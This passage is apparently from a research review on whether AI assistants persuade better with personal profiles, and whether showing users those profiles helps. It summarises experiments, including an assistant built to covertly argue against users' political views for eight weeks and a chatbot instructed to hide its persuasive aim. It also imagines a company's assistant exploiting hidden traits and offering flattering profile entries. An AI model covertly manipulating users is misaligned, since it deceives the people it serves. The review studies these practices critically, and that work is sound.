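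The results may differ partly because the messages targeted different traits. Teeny and Matz argue that demographic tailoring should do little for people who don't think of themselves in those terms, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their own result doesn't rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI. The outcome measure matters too. Simchon and his co-authors asked people how persuasive they found each ad, while the largest experiment measured whether opinions changed.

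Results from 2026 are no more consistent. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people judge a flood-defence budget for an imaginary city, then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant announced that they would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. It had no detectable effect on whether people approved the budget.

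In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored donation appeals raised more money than a generic one in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong demographic group did worst in both. The climate letters in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) had no reliable effect on parents' policy support or donations, with or without personalisation, so they provide little evidence about how much tailoring adds to a message that works.

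These experiments also guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an everyday assistant that 3,160 people used for three months. For the last eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert version never mentioned basic income to four in ten of its users.

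Velez and colleagues didn't test personalisation, but their result suggests that the other experiments overstate how much political persuasion would happen in ordinary use. The result may not apply to shopping or travel, where users often ask for recommendations and the assistant doesn't need to change the subject.

Together, the experiments suggest that personal information currently adds little to an argument's persuasiveness, though it may add more when it concerns personality. Participants usually supplied the information themselves, whereas an everyday assistant would have to infer it and would get some of it wrong. The experiments also fixed the position the model argued for, so they don't show how easily people fall for a false claim prompted by a profile, such as the denial that there were direct flights to Hawaii.

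### Spotting ads aimed at one's own personality

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that self-knowledge can help. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups, usually using personal data. The paper reports two experiments with 828 participants in total. Those in the first were British women aged 18 to 40. Both experiments used ten beauty ads from an earlier study, five for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show".

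In the first experiment, 145 women completed an eight-question test of extraversion. They then had to spend at least a minute on a screen showing whether they were extraverted or introverted and how they compared with 100 people their age. The 139 women in the control group did the same for an unrelated trait, their affinity for technology, and took the extraversion test only after judging the ads. For each ad, everyone answered "Do you think this ad is targeted at you?"

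The control group answered correctly 64% of the time and the feedback group 90% of the time, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 35). The feedback helped both introverts and extraverts, at every level of education.

The second experiment, with 544 people, tested which part of this procedure had helped. Nobody received feedback until after judging the ads.

| What participants did before judging the ads | Correct answers |
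|---|---|
| Read about affinity for technology | 70% |
| Read about it and completed its questionnaire | 67% |
| Read about extraversion | 72% |
| Read about it and completed its questionnaire | 83% |

Reading about extraversion made no clear difference. Answering questions about their own extraversion did help people, even though nobody told them the result.

### What the accuracy scores measured

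The 90% needs careful interpretation because the researchers scored answers against the same label that the feedback had supplied. A woman whose test put her in the extraverted half counted as correct if she said that the extraverted ads were for her and the introverted ones were not. The feedback group had just read "You are extraverted" or "You are introverted", so they could score well just by sorting the ads into loud and quiet ones and saying that the kind matching their label was for them.

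Suppose a woman in the control group can tell perfectly which ads are for extraverts. She scores 100% if she and the test agree about her personality, but 0% if she thinks of herself as an introvert and the test puts her just on the extraverted side. The control group's 64% may therefore understate how often they saw the tailoring, because some of them may have seen it but disagreed with the test about themselves. The detailed results fit this explanation, since moderately extraverted women had low scores in the control group and gained a lot from the feedback.

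The labels were not arbitrary, though. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers assigned them by comparing participants with a large, mostly American sample. Comparing control participants with one another instead changed 73 introverts' labels to extravert. Of these participants, 54 scored worse under the new label, so the original had usually been closer to how they saw themselves. Giving some participants false labels would show how much of the improvement came from following the feedback. If introverts who read "You are extraverted" also matched that label 90% of the time, the score would mostly measure how readily people accept what a test says about them.

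The second experiment largely avoids this problem, because participants had no label to follow. The scoring may still have somewhat favoured the questionnaire group, who had just given the answers that determined their type and could choose ads to match. The statistical evidence is also weaker. The benefit over reading a description was 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 20. When the extraversion questionnaire was compared directly with the technology one, the interval for its added benefit just included zero.

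If the result holds, it suggests that reflection produced much of the benefit. That matters for a profile display because reading a panel requires less reflection than answering eight questions about oneself. Everyone who received feedback in the first experiment had also completed the questionnaire, so neither experiment shows that reading a profile helps on its own. The figures of 90% with feedback and 83% without it suggest that feedback adds some benefit, but they come from separate experiments. The clearest evidence for feedback comes from the moderately extraverted women, who benefited from it in the first experiment but not from the questionnaire alone in the second.

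Participants also had help that an assistant's users would lack. The instructions told them that the ads targeted different personality types and asked them to identify the ones aimed at their own type. They saw ads of both kinds, so they could compare "Love the spotlight" with a quieter message. Someone chatting with an assistant usually sees only the version meant for them, and nobody has told them to look for tailoring.

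### Warnings about tailored political ads

People may also recognise a tailored ad without resisting it. An extravert may see why a cosmetics company chose "Love the spotlight" for her and still want the lipstick. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues didn't ask participants how appealing the ads were, and they left open whether better detection would make people less susceptible.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) addressed part of that question in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They used a language model to estimate how well the text of political ads that British Facebook users had seen between 2019 and 2021 would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience. Participants came from the top or bottom 30% for this trait. Each saw five ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did.

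Five of the matching ads came with a popup that participants had to close. In the final version, it warned that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably due to microtargeting. Participants rated each ad on several statements, such as whether they liked it and would click on its link. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, as estimated by the researchers' model.

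| Study | Participants | Untailored ads | Tailored ads with warning | Tailored ads without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Tailored ads scored higher than untailored ones in every study. The warning lowered their ratings by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last difference was statistically significant (p = .046). Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warnings had no meaningful effect.

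The title's claim that the warnings failed to eliminate the advantage is well supported, but the stronger conclusion that their effect was negligible is not. The researchers counted the effect as negligible if it was smaller than 0.126 points. The advantage of tailoring was 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still counted as negligible. A rough pooling of the three studies gives a warning effect of about 0.04 points, around a quarter of the advantage, with an interval from just above zero to 0.08.

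The design may also have hidden some of the popup's benefit. Each participant saw tailored ads with and without the popup, and all of them knew that some tailored ads would carry no warning. In the second and third studies, the instructions also explained microtargeting to everyone before the first ad. People may therefore have been suspicious of the ads without popups too, which would shrink the popup's measured effect. A pilot with 565 people used separate groups, but it was too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

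These studies have two main limits as evidence about profile displays. The popup didn't tell participants which trait the ad matched or where they stood on it, so the studies tested a warning without a profile. They also measured participants' ratings of the ad, not changes in their opinions. A participant could rate an ad as persuasive because they recognised how well it suited them, and still not be persuaded.

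### Disclosures that did reduce persuasion

In another experiment, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) told some readers that an AI had written a message about public policy. Almost 95% of them believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

Disclosing the system's aim seems to work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim.

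Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 when people could read the instructions. Those who read them also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so they hadn't simply lost interest.

It is hard to say why this disclosure worked better than the popups, because the two experiments differ in many ways, including how they measured persuasion. One likely reason is that participants learned from the popup that an ad suited their personality, which is not obviously a reason to disagree with it, but learned from the instructions that the chatbot would push a particular view and hide that it was doing so. A profile panel is more like the popup, because an entry such as "values security" doesn't show which belief or product the assistant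 is promoting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot didn't tailor its arguments to participants' traits, so their result shows the value of revealing persuasive intent, not a profile.

How the advertiser got the information also matters. According to Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' summary, Kim, Barasz and John found in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019) that ads became less effective when people learned of targeting they considered unacceptable. People objected to advertisers using information from outside the platform and inferring information that users had not provided. Carrella and colleagues suspect that their own warnings worked poorly partly because neither objection applied, since participants knew that the personality scores came from surveys they had answered on the same platform.

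An assistant's profile falls between these cases because it comes from the user's own conversations, but the user never stated most of it. Showing the profile could make people resist the assistant's advice, particularly if it contains unexpected inferences like those that bothered participants in the Reflective Layer interviews. But people who resist because they are offended may reject good advice along with bad, and none of these experiments tested whether disclosure made people resist wrong claims more than right ones.

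### When disclosure could make a message more persuasive

Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have read the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. For someone choosing a holiday, "tailored to appeal to you" sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. The feedback in the extraversion experiments could have had a similar effect, because it taught women which ads were "for them", and this might help the advertiser.

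The effect of openly tailoring a message may depend on the assistant's tone. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, mentioning the participant's background made a neutral assistant less persuasive. When the assistant was warm, with praise and emojis, mentioning it made the assistant about 4 points more persuasive than warmth alone in their model. That increase could be due to chance, and the warm, personalised assistant was still no more persuasive than the plain one. But the effect of mentioning the participant's background differed significantly between the two tones, so stating the tailoring openly may not always put people on their guard.

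An accurate profile could be a particular problem because it may reassure users just when the assistant has what it needs to tailor its arguments well. In the TalkTuner interviews, about half of the participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how well its profile fitted them. A wrong profile gives users a useful warning, but messages tailored to it probably wouldn't have persuaded them anyway. In the donation study, appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones.

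None of these experiments shows that disclosing tailoring increases persuasion on average. In all three of Carrella and colleagues' studies, the estimated effect of the warning was a slight decrease in persuasion.

### An assistant that tailors every turn

A warning can appear just before an ad because an ad is a single message, but a conversation may contain dozens of small choices about which facts to mention, what tone to take and which option to put first. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closest to testing this kind of tailoring. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn and was told to infer their state and adapt its reply.

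Participants learned about this only after the second conversation. Before that, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points, and ratings were lower overall. But participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved that way in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones.

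People seemed to recognise the influence without resisting it, but the evidence for this is weak. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a real drop in opinion change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. The adaptive chatbot also had different instructions from the ordinary one, and these, rather than the measurements, may explain its advantage. Designers can still learn from one participant's comment that, even after learning about the sensors, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the data. A panel that lists a user's traits could leave people equally unsure, because it doesn't show how those traits shaped a particular reply.

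Users sometimes notice persuasion over a longer period. In the eight-week experiment, users of the covertly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely than others to say that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. Yet they trusted it about as much as the control group did, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown their suspicion.

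Controls like TalkTuner's would let users make the comparison that the ad experiments provided. A user could change "anxious" to "ambitious" and see whether the pension recommendation itself changes or only its wording, as long as the control alters the profile that shapes the answers.

The most important difference from the ad experiments may be who writes the profile. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gave participants truthful feedback and had nothing to sell them. A company that profits from persuading its users would have reason to leave out the trait its assistant was exploiting, or to choose flattering entries that make the next recommendation feel natural. For example, a panel might describe a user as "independent-minded" shortly before the assistant suggests an investment that most advisers would reject, which would make the profile part of the tailored message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr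 raise a similar concern about disclosures of intent, which depend on what the company chooses to report, and argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that self-reflection exercises don't need the platform's cooperation. An independent website or a printed leaflet could offer the questionnaire. This would avoid the conflict of interest, but the questionnaire would have to cover the traits that assistants exploit. It also couldn't tell users what a particular assistant had concluded about them, so a woman who correctly thinks of herself as an introvert would still not know that the assistant was treating her as an extravert.

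## Surveys and deployed profile pages

For more than a decade, Google and Facebook have run pages where users can see some of the interests and traits the companies use to choose ads for them. Studies of these pages show what happens when a profile display is part of an ordinary product, including how many people never find it.

This evidence is indirectly relevant to an assistant that displays its own profile of the user, because an ad profile affects which ads someone sees, and nobody in these studies had to decide whether to believe an answer. The studies can show whether people notice a profile page, whether the page is accurate and complete, and how it affects their privacy worries, but not whether it improves the acceptance gap.

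### What Facebook users found on their own pages

*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports a September 2018 Pew Research Center survey of a nationally representative sample of 963 American adults with Facebook accounts. During the survey, respondents opened their own "Your ad preferences" page, which listed the categories Facebook had put them in.

| Respondents who... | Share of all 963 |
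|---|---|
| Found categories listed for them | 88% |
| Had not known the list existed | 74% |
| Said it reflected their interests very or somewhat accurately | 59% |
| Said it was not very or not at all accurate | 27% |
| Were not comfortable with Facebook making the list | 51% |

Another 11% found an empty page, and Pew didn't ask them the later questions. Among people who had categories, 84% had not known about the list and 58% were uncomfortable with it.

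An ordinary survey would have asked people about a list they had never seen, so their answers would have depended on guesses about what was in it, which can be quite wrong. In another Pew survey that year, 71% of American social media users thought the platforms could easily work out their politics. When Facebook users looked at their own pages, only 51% found a political label, and only 37% found one they considered accurate. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Facebook may have been able to work out someone's politics without listing it.

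Sending everyone to the page also brought in people who would never have gone there on their own. According to Pew Research Center's *The longer and more often people use Facebook, the more ad preferences*, a later analysis of the same survey, only 14% had known about the page. Awareness was higher among people who had changed their privacy settings in the past year (17%) than among those who hadn't (10%). A survey of existing visitors would therefore have missed most users and overrepresented those who already paid attention to privacy.

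The survey doesn't show whether the page itself made people uncomfortable, because Pew asked about comfort only after they had seen it. The question was also about Facebook making the list, and someone could object to that and still be glad to read the list.

Of the people who thought their list was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate. Inaccurate inferences also caused more discomfort in the Reflective Layer interviews. This is slightly odd if the worry is privacy, because an accurate list reveals more about someone than an inaccurate one. People may dislike being misdescribed, or those who already disliked Facebook's profiling may have been more likely to call its list inaccurate.

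Some disagreements about accuracy probably came from the labels themselves. Facebook gave 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", which meant their activity aligned with a particular culture. Of these users, 57% belonged to that group and 39% did not. Someone who read the label as a statement about their race could call it wrong when Facebook meant only an interest. Political labels also fitted moderates worst, with 36% of self-described moderates who had a label saying it didn't describe them well, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. Users would have the same difficulty with an assistant's panel that read "beginner" or "cautious", because they can't tell whether an entry is wrong without knowing what the company means by it.

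### How accurate the entries were

Google's page was fairly accurate on basic facts. In 2014, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues asked 501 people for their age and gender and for a copy of what their page showed (*The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, 2018). Google listed two guesses for each attribute, one for ads on its own services and one for ads elsewhere on the web. The table covers the 397 respondents in the final sample who were logged in to Google.

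| Google's guess | Right | Wrong | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, on Google's services | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| Gender, across the web | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Age, on Google's services | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Age, across the web | 65% | 16% | 18% |

When the page did give a gender for use across the web, it was right about 90% of the time. Some of the correct entries may not have been inferred, because users can tell Google their age and gender directly. Still, leaving a quarter of entries blank is a sensible design, because it gave users who saw a guess good reason to believe it.

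Lists of interests were less impressive. *Quantity vs Quality* collected the profiles that advertising companies had built of 220 people. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests listed for them, according to the summary in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke and Golla, 2023). Strong interest is a demanding test, since listing "cooking" for someone with a mild interest in it isn't a mistake. But a user reading such a list would find that most of it described them only loosely.

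### What the pages left out

A profile page can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the company uses the profile. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) compared users' listed interests with the ads they received. The median user had 320 interests, of which between 247 and 318 were unrelated to any of the ads, depending on how strictly a match was defined. The comparison relied on similarity of meaning, so it would have missed an advertiser who used an interest in hiking to sell insurance. Even so, a user who read all 320 interests would have had little idea which ones affected the ads they saw.

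Facebook's ad-preferences page also left out all the information that came from data brokers, including Acxiom and Experian. Until October 2018, advertisers on Facebook could use these brokers' records, which covered things such as income, net worth and purchases, to choose audiences. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, estimated that more than 90% of American accounts had broker data linked to them.

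Venkatadri and colleagues revealed the missing entries by buying a separate ad for each broker attribute. Facebook delivered each ad only to people whom a broker had listed with that attribute, so recipients learned of the listing. The 183 American volunteers rated around 40% of the attributes "not at all accurate". For attributes about investments, the share was 56%. Users could neither see nor correct these errors. Pew finished its survey on October 1, 2018, so the respondents who found their lists accurate had probably seen only the part that Facebook chose to display.

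Facebook's explanations of individual ads had similar gaps. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, bought ads aimed at volunteers and collected each ad's "Why am I seeing this?" message. When they targeted an ad by two or three attributes, the message named only one. If the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, it named the more common one. Some messages also suggested that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people in a particular place, even though the researchers had not chosen a location.

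An advertiser could exploit this by pairing a sensitive attribute with a very common one, since the user would probably see only the common one. An assistant's explanation could mislead in the same way even if it were true. For example, the assistant might tell the traveller to Hawaii that it had considered their interest in beaches, but not that it had removed the direct flights because of a guess about their income.

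Google's page also may not have matched the profile behind its ads. Farke and Golla describe an experiment by Datta and colleagues in which visiting certain websites changed the ads people received but not the interests on the page. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether Google used the inferences it displayed.

Newer advertising systems may widen the gap. Meta now has AI tools that find an audience from people's browsing, purchases and responses to earlier ads, so advertisers don't have to name an interest. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested whether users could still control which ads they saw. They recruited 201 Facebook users and had a randomly chosen group mark "See less" for ads about either parenting or body weight control. This did not significantly reduce the number of ads on those topics. The explanations shown with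 the ads also didn't make clear why people were still getting them.

The experiment may have missed a real effect. At the start, 141 of the 201 participants had seen no ads on their topic, so there was nothing to reduce for them. The researchers also asked participants to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which may have signalled new interest. Castleman and Korolova had no comparison with the older system, so their suggestion that AI targeting weakened the control is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. If a system no longer relies on a category called "parenting", switching that category off may do very little. Changing the labels on a profile panel could likewise have little effect on an assistant that works from activations.

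### A page that few people open

Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to see the personal data that companies hold about them. A company can respond by building a page that shows this data, but making it available doesn't ensure that users are informed.

Facebook linked to its list of a user's interests from every user's settings, but about six in seven of the people who had a list did not know about it. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) notes that very few users were aware they could add or remove interests. Google did somewhat better with My Activity, a page that lists a user's searches, videos and map use. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) studied 153 people who had used Google accounts for more than three years. Before the study, 36% had visited the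 page, which had been available for over four years. The share among all users may be lower, because people who volunteer for online privacy studies may be unusually likely to look.

In the earliest of these studies, about 5% of Tschantz and colleagues' 2014 sample had opted out of personalised ads on Google's services. By 2022, 37 of the 170 people (22%) in Farke and Golla's sample had turned ad personalisation off. The samples differ too much to establish a trend. Turning personalisation off also takes much less effort than reading a list of interests and correcting the wrong ones.

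Low awareness limits how much even an excellent profile page can help. Suppose a page halved the number of wrong answers its readers accepted. If only 14% of users read it, and they were otherwise typical, wrong answers accepted across all users would fall by only 7%. A trial that sent every participant to the page would measure a 50% reduction, which people could easily mistake for the deployed product's effect.

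People who do look may also get an unreliable account. Privacy International's *No, Facebook is not telling you everything* found that Facebook's tool for downloading advertising data gave an incomplete list of advertisers, which changed over time. Most users could not discover this because they would need to know which advertisers were missing.

### What people expect a language model to infer

Users would need a profile page less if they could guess what an assistant infers from their messages. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 240 American adults. Each participant read four short comments that resembled online posts and rated how likely a language model was to be able to infer each of eight attributes, including age, income and occupation. The researchers chose each comment to reveal one attribute.

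On average, participants recognised that attribute 48% of the time. Random guessing on the five-point scale would have succeeded 40% of the time, because two of the five answers counted as correct. Participants were best at location (67%) and worst at occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none.

The 48% has a weakness as a measure, because it ignores false alarms. A participant who marked every attribute "likely" would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a second score for each comment:

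weighted score = ½ × (1 if the participant recognised the revealed attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (number of other attributes correctly ruled out ÷ 7)

Participants averaged 0.58, slightly above the 0.50 they would have scored by marking every attribute "likely", or every attribute "unlikely", without reading the comment. By that standard, they had only a slight idea of what a model could infer. The paper makes them look more capable by comparing their average with 0.40 for random answers, which score that low only because a fifth of them fall on the neutral midpoint, which always counts as wrong.

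Participants may have been a little better at judging what a model could infer than their scores suggest. One comment mentioned turning 30 and driving people around, and the expected answer was the writer's job as a taxi driver. A participant who thought a model could infer the writer's age would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones. Using an assistant apparently doesn't teach people what it can infer, probably because the assistant rarely gives them feedback. This is one of the better arguments for displaying a profile.

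After each set of guesses, Wang and colleagues revealed the attribute and asked participants how concerned they would be about including the comment in a chat. Forty-four percent were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, 28% about some of them, and 28% about none.

These figures don't show that learning about the inference caused the concern. In a pilot, the researchers asked about concern both before and after this, but they dropped the earlier question because they found the changes hard to interpret. The comments were also synthetic, so participants were imagining how they would feel if the words were their own. That may be why they were about equally concerned whichever attribute the comment revealed. They also knew the study was about privacy when they gave their ratings, which could have made them more wary than in an ordinary chat.

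### What assistants show their users

Current assistants mostly let people see memories, not inferences. Monteiro and colleagues note that modern chatbot platforms have pages for reading and deleting memories, but they mention no mainstream assistant that lists its inferences separately. Their study and most other research on how people understand assistants' memory used ChatGPT, so the findings are little help in judging how well the equivalent pages in Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini work.

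A written summary, such as the one OpenAI adopted for ChatGPT in 2026, can make it hard to tell what the user said from what the assistant inferred. If one paragraph mentioned both a sick-leave email and pressure at work, the user would have to work out which one they had told the assistant about.

If a user deletes a note about sick leave, the assistant can no longer retrieve it, but the model can still draw the same conclusion from the next message about a doctor's appointment. The user would see a shorter list and might underestimate how much the assistant can still infer about them.

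Advertising makes the omission more serious. According to Monteiro and colleagues, OpenAI has introduced ads personalised to the content of conversations. A memory page shows what the assistant keeps for later answers, which may differ from what an ad system infers from the current chat. Facebook's page left out the broker data that its advertisers were using, so a profile page may not show everything used for advertising. Given how participants in the Reflective Layer study felt about advertisers, they would presumably most want to see the information used for ads.

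### Whether seeing a profile makes people more worried

In two studies of Google's pages, people's average concern fell after they saw how much the company had recorded.

Farke and colleagues asked 153 participants how concerned they were about the amount of information Google collected. The participants then spent two minutes browsing their own My Activity page, looked at up to nine of their past searches, videos and map activities, and later answered the question again. A third expressed surprise at what they saw, and 35% said Google had collected more than they expected. Yet many more participants became less concerned than more concerned.

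Google's My Activity page shows what Google has recorded about users but not what it infers from those records. Farke and Golla suspected that the page reassured people because it didn't connect the two. In a follow-up study, 170 people looked at some of their own activities and chose the interests they thought Google would infer from each. Average concern did not change after this task. The 133 participants with ad personalisation switched on then saw the interests Google had assigned to them, a median of 180 each, and average concern fell.

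| What participants did | Concern fell | Concern stayed the same | Concern rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed their recorded activity (153 people) | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Guessed Google's inferences from their activity (170 people) | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Viewed Google's inferences (133 people) | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The real list reassured people largely because it was bland. Participants had often chosen specific labels, such as a particular video game or sports team, while Google's were broader, closer to "sports". Mistakes in the list reassured others, including one participant who said "a lot is so wrong it doesn't matter".

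Neither study had a control group, so something other than the pages may have caused part of the change. Participants in the My Activity study also read Google's reasons for collecting the data before giving their second rating, and about two thirds found those reasons appropriate. The final question in the follow-up seems to have been about Google learning people's interests rather than its data collection as a whole, and people may find that narrower practice less worrying. Both studies also required people to install a browser extension and sign in to Google, which the most worried people would probably refuse to do.

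Other research, however, suggests that seeing inferred data can make people uneasy. Farke and colleagues cite a study by Herder and van Maaren in which removing inferred data from a dashboard increased trust and reduced perceived risk. They also cite work by Rader suggesting that people became more concerned when they were more aware of what companies can learn by combining data. Both reactions appeared in the Reflective Layer interviews, often in the same person.

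These results probably differ because the effect depends on what the display contains. A log of familiar searches or a list of broad interests tends to reassure people, while a specific conclusion they didn't expect can unsettle them. No study has confirmed this by showing the same people both kinds of display. If it is right, a company could reduce its users' worry just by making the entries vaguer.

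### Worry that matches the exposure

A fall in worry is good for users only if they were too worried before. As with trust, the aim is for worry to match the facts, in this case what a company has inferred about someone and what it can do with that information. People who worry too much suffer needlessly and may give up a useful service, while those who worry too little may share things they would otherwise have kept private.

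Google's users probably included both. Before they saw anything, 22 people in the follow-up study were concerned about Google selling their data. Farke and Golla think some of them were confusing selling personal information with selling ads targeted using it. A page that explained the difference could reasonably make those people less worried.

But Farke and Golla think that many of their participants were falsely reassured, because people judge each broad label separately and find it harmless, although the combination can be very revealing. They call this the "generic paradox." If half the population shared each of 20 interests, and the interests were independent, about one person in a million (1 in 2^20) would have all 20. Real interests overlap, so it would take more than 20 to narrow the population that far, but the median participant had 180.

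The average change in concern doesn't show how many people lost a mistaken fear and how many lost a justified one. Neither study measured each person's actual exposure, such as how sensitive the inferences about them were or who had used those inferences. Participants' plans are only slightly more informative. A quarter of the My Activity participants intended to use Google differently, and those who had become more concerned were much more likely to say so. But nobody checked whether the people who planned to change did so, or whether they were the most exposed.

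A better example is a field study by Weinshel and colleagues, which Farke and Golla summarise. People installed a browser extension that showed them what trackers could infer from their browsing. Afterwards, they understood more accurately how tracking worked and were more likely to take action. These changes are better signs of a useful display than a rise or fall in concern, though trackers are easier to block than an assistant that a person wants to keep talking to.

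Companies have less reason to aim for accuracy. Farke and colleagues concluded that dashboards like My Activity are good for their providers because they build trust without necessarily changing what users do. An assistant's memory page could build trust in the same way even if every entry were true. A user who found only their dog's name and a preference for short answers there might conclude that the assistant had very little information about them, while the model was inferring their income and health from each new message.

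## Studies of how people change what they reveal when they know they are profiled

A user who sees what an assistant has inferred about them may behave differently, which changes what the assistant can infer next. For example, a user who sees the label "cautious with money" could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the user does | Effect on the user | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
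| Correcting | Changes the entry because it is wrong | Advice fits them better | Becomes more accurate |
| Withholding | Stops mentioning money | More privacy, but vaguer advice | Has less to go on |
| Feigning | Pretends to spend freely to get better suggestions | Better answers or unsuitable ones | Becomes false |
| Conforming | Starts to see themselves as cautious and acts that way | Depends on whether caution suits them | Looks more accurate than it was |

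Correcting an error in a profile helps both the user and the company. Giving false information may also help the user, but it can make other people's profiles less accurate if the company learns from it.

No experiment seems to have shown people an assistant's own profile of them and then measured how their later messages changed. Studies of assistants mostly cover how people correct a profile or withhold information. The best experiments on how people try to steer an algorithm come from music recommendations and applicant assessment, and the evidence on whether people conform to a profile comes mostly from advertising.

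### Correcting some entries and restricting others

In the Reflective Layer interviews, Monteiro and colleagues found that some participants wanted to correct or remove wrong entries. When the tool recorded one woman's single request as a habit, she wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time". Other participants didn't mind the system keeping an accurate entry but wanted to limit who else could use it.

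A panel with only an edit button lets users change an entry but not choose who sees it. To keep a true entry from advertisers, they would have to delete it or replace it with a false one, and the assistant would lose accurate information that they were happy for it to have.

Controls can also make honest corrections easier, though they make false entries just as easy. Chen and colleagues report that five of the people who tried TalkTuner, a dashboard built on Llama 2, preferred its buttons to writing prompts. One disliked having to type out their personal details repeatedly.

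### Who holds back

Most evidence of withholding comes from people who suspected a chatbot might profile them but had not seen a profile. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 10 of 21 people who used chatbots for their mental health took steps to protect what they shared. One kept her prompts "super anonymous" so the chatbot couldn't build a "dossier" on her. Of the 11 who took no steps, five thought precautions were pointless.

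Withholding information can make an assistant's advice worse. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women seeking information about sexual and reproductive health, 15 of whom left out details such as their name, age or symptoms. One accepted that she got general answers because of how she asked. General answers may be enough for learning how a contraceptive works, but they could miss a detail that means someone should see a doctor.

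In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy.

*Tailored to you* tested this in an experiment with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. People in every group disclosed more personal details over the five days, but the increase was faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without (p = .052 after correction). People with the remembering chatbot did not report that their conversations were more intimate, so they may not have noticed the difference.

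The effect is small, and the researchers had not planned this analysis, but there is no sign in it that being remembered makes people hold back. Participants saw no profile, and the researchers told the chatbot to use only what people had stated. People might react quite differently to seeing a profile that includes inferences about them.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a visible panel with ten computer science students. The students first spent an hour using a copy of ChatGPT for tasks that contained personal details, such as drafting emails and summarising documents. A few days later they did similar tasks with a panel that opened when they tried to send a name, address or other identifier. The panel offered to remove the detail, replace it with a fake one or make it more general. Students paid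 little attention to privacy in the first session but often protected details in the second, sometimes by editing the text themselves.

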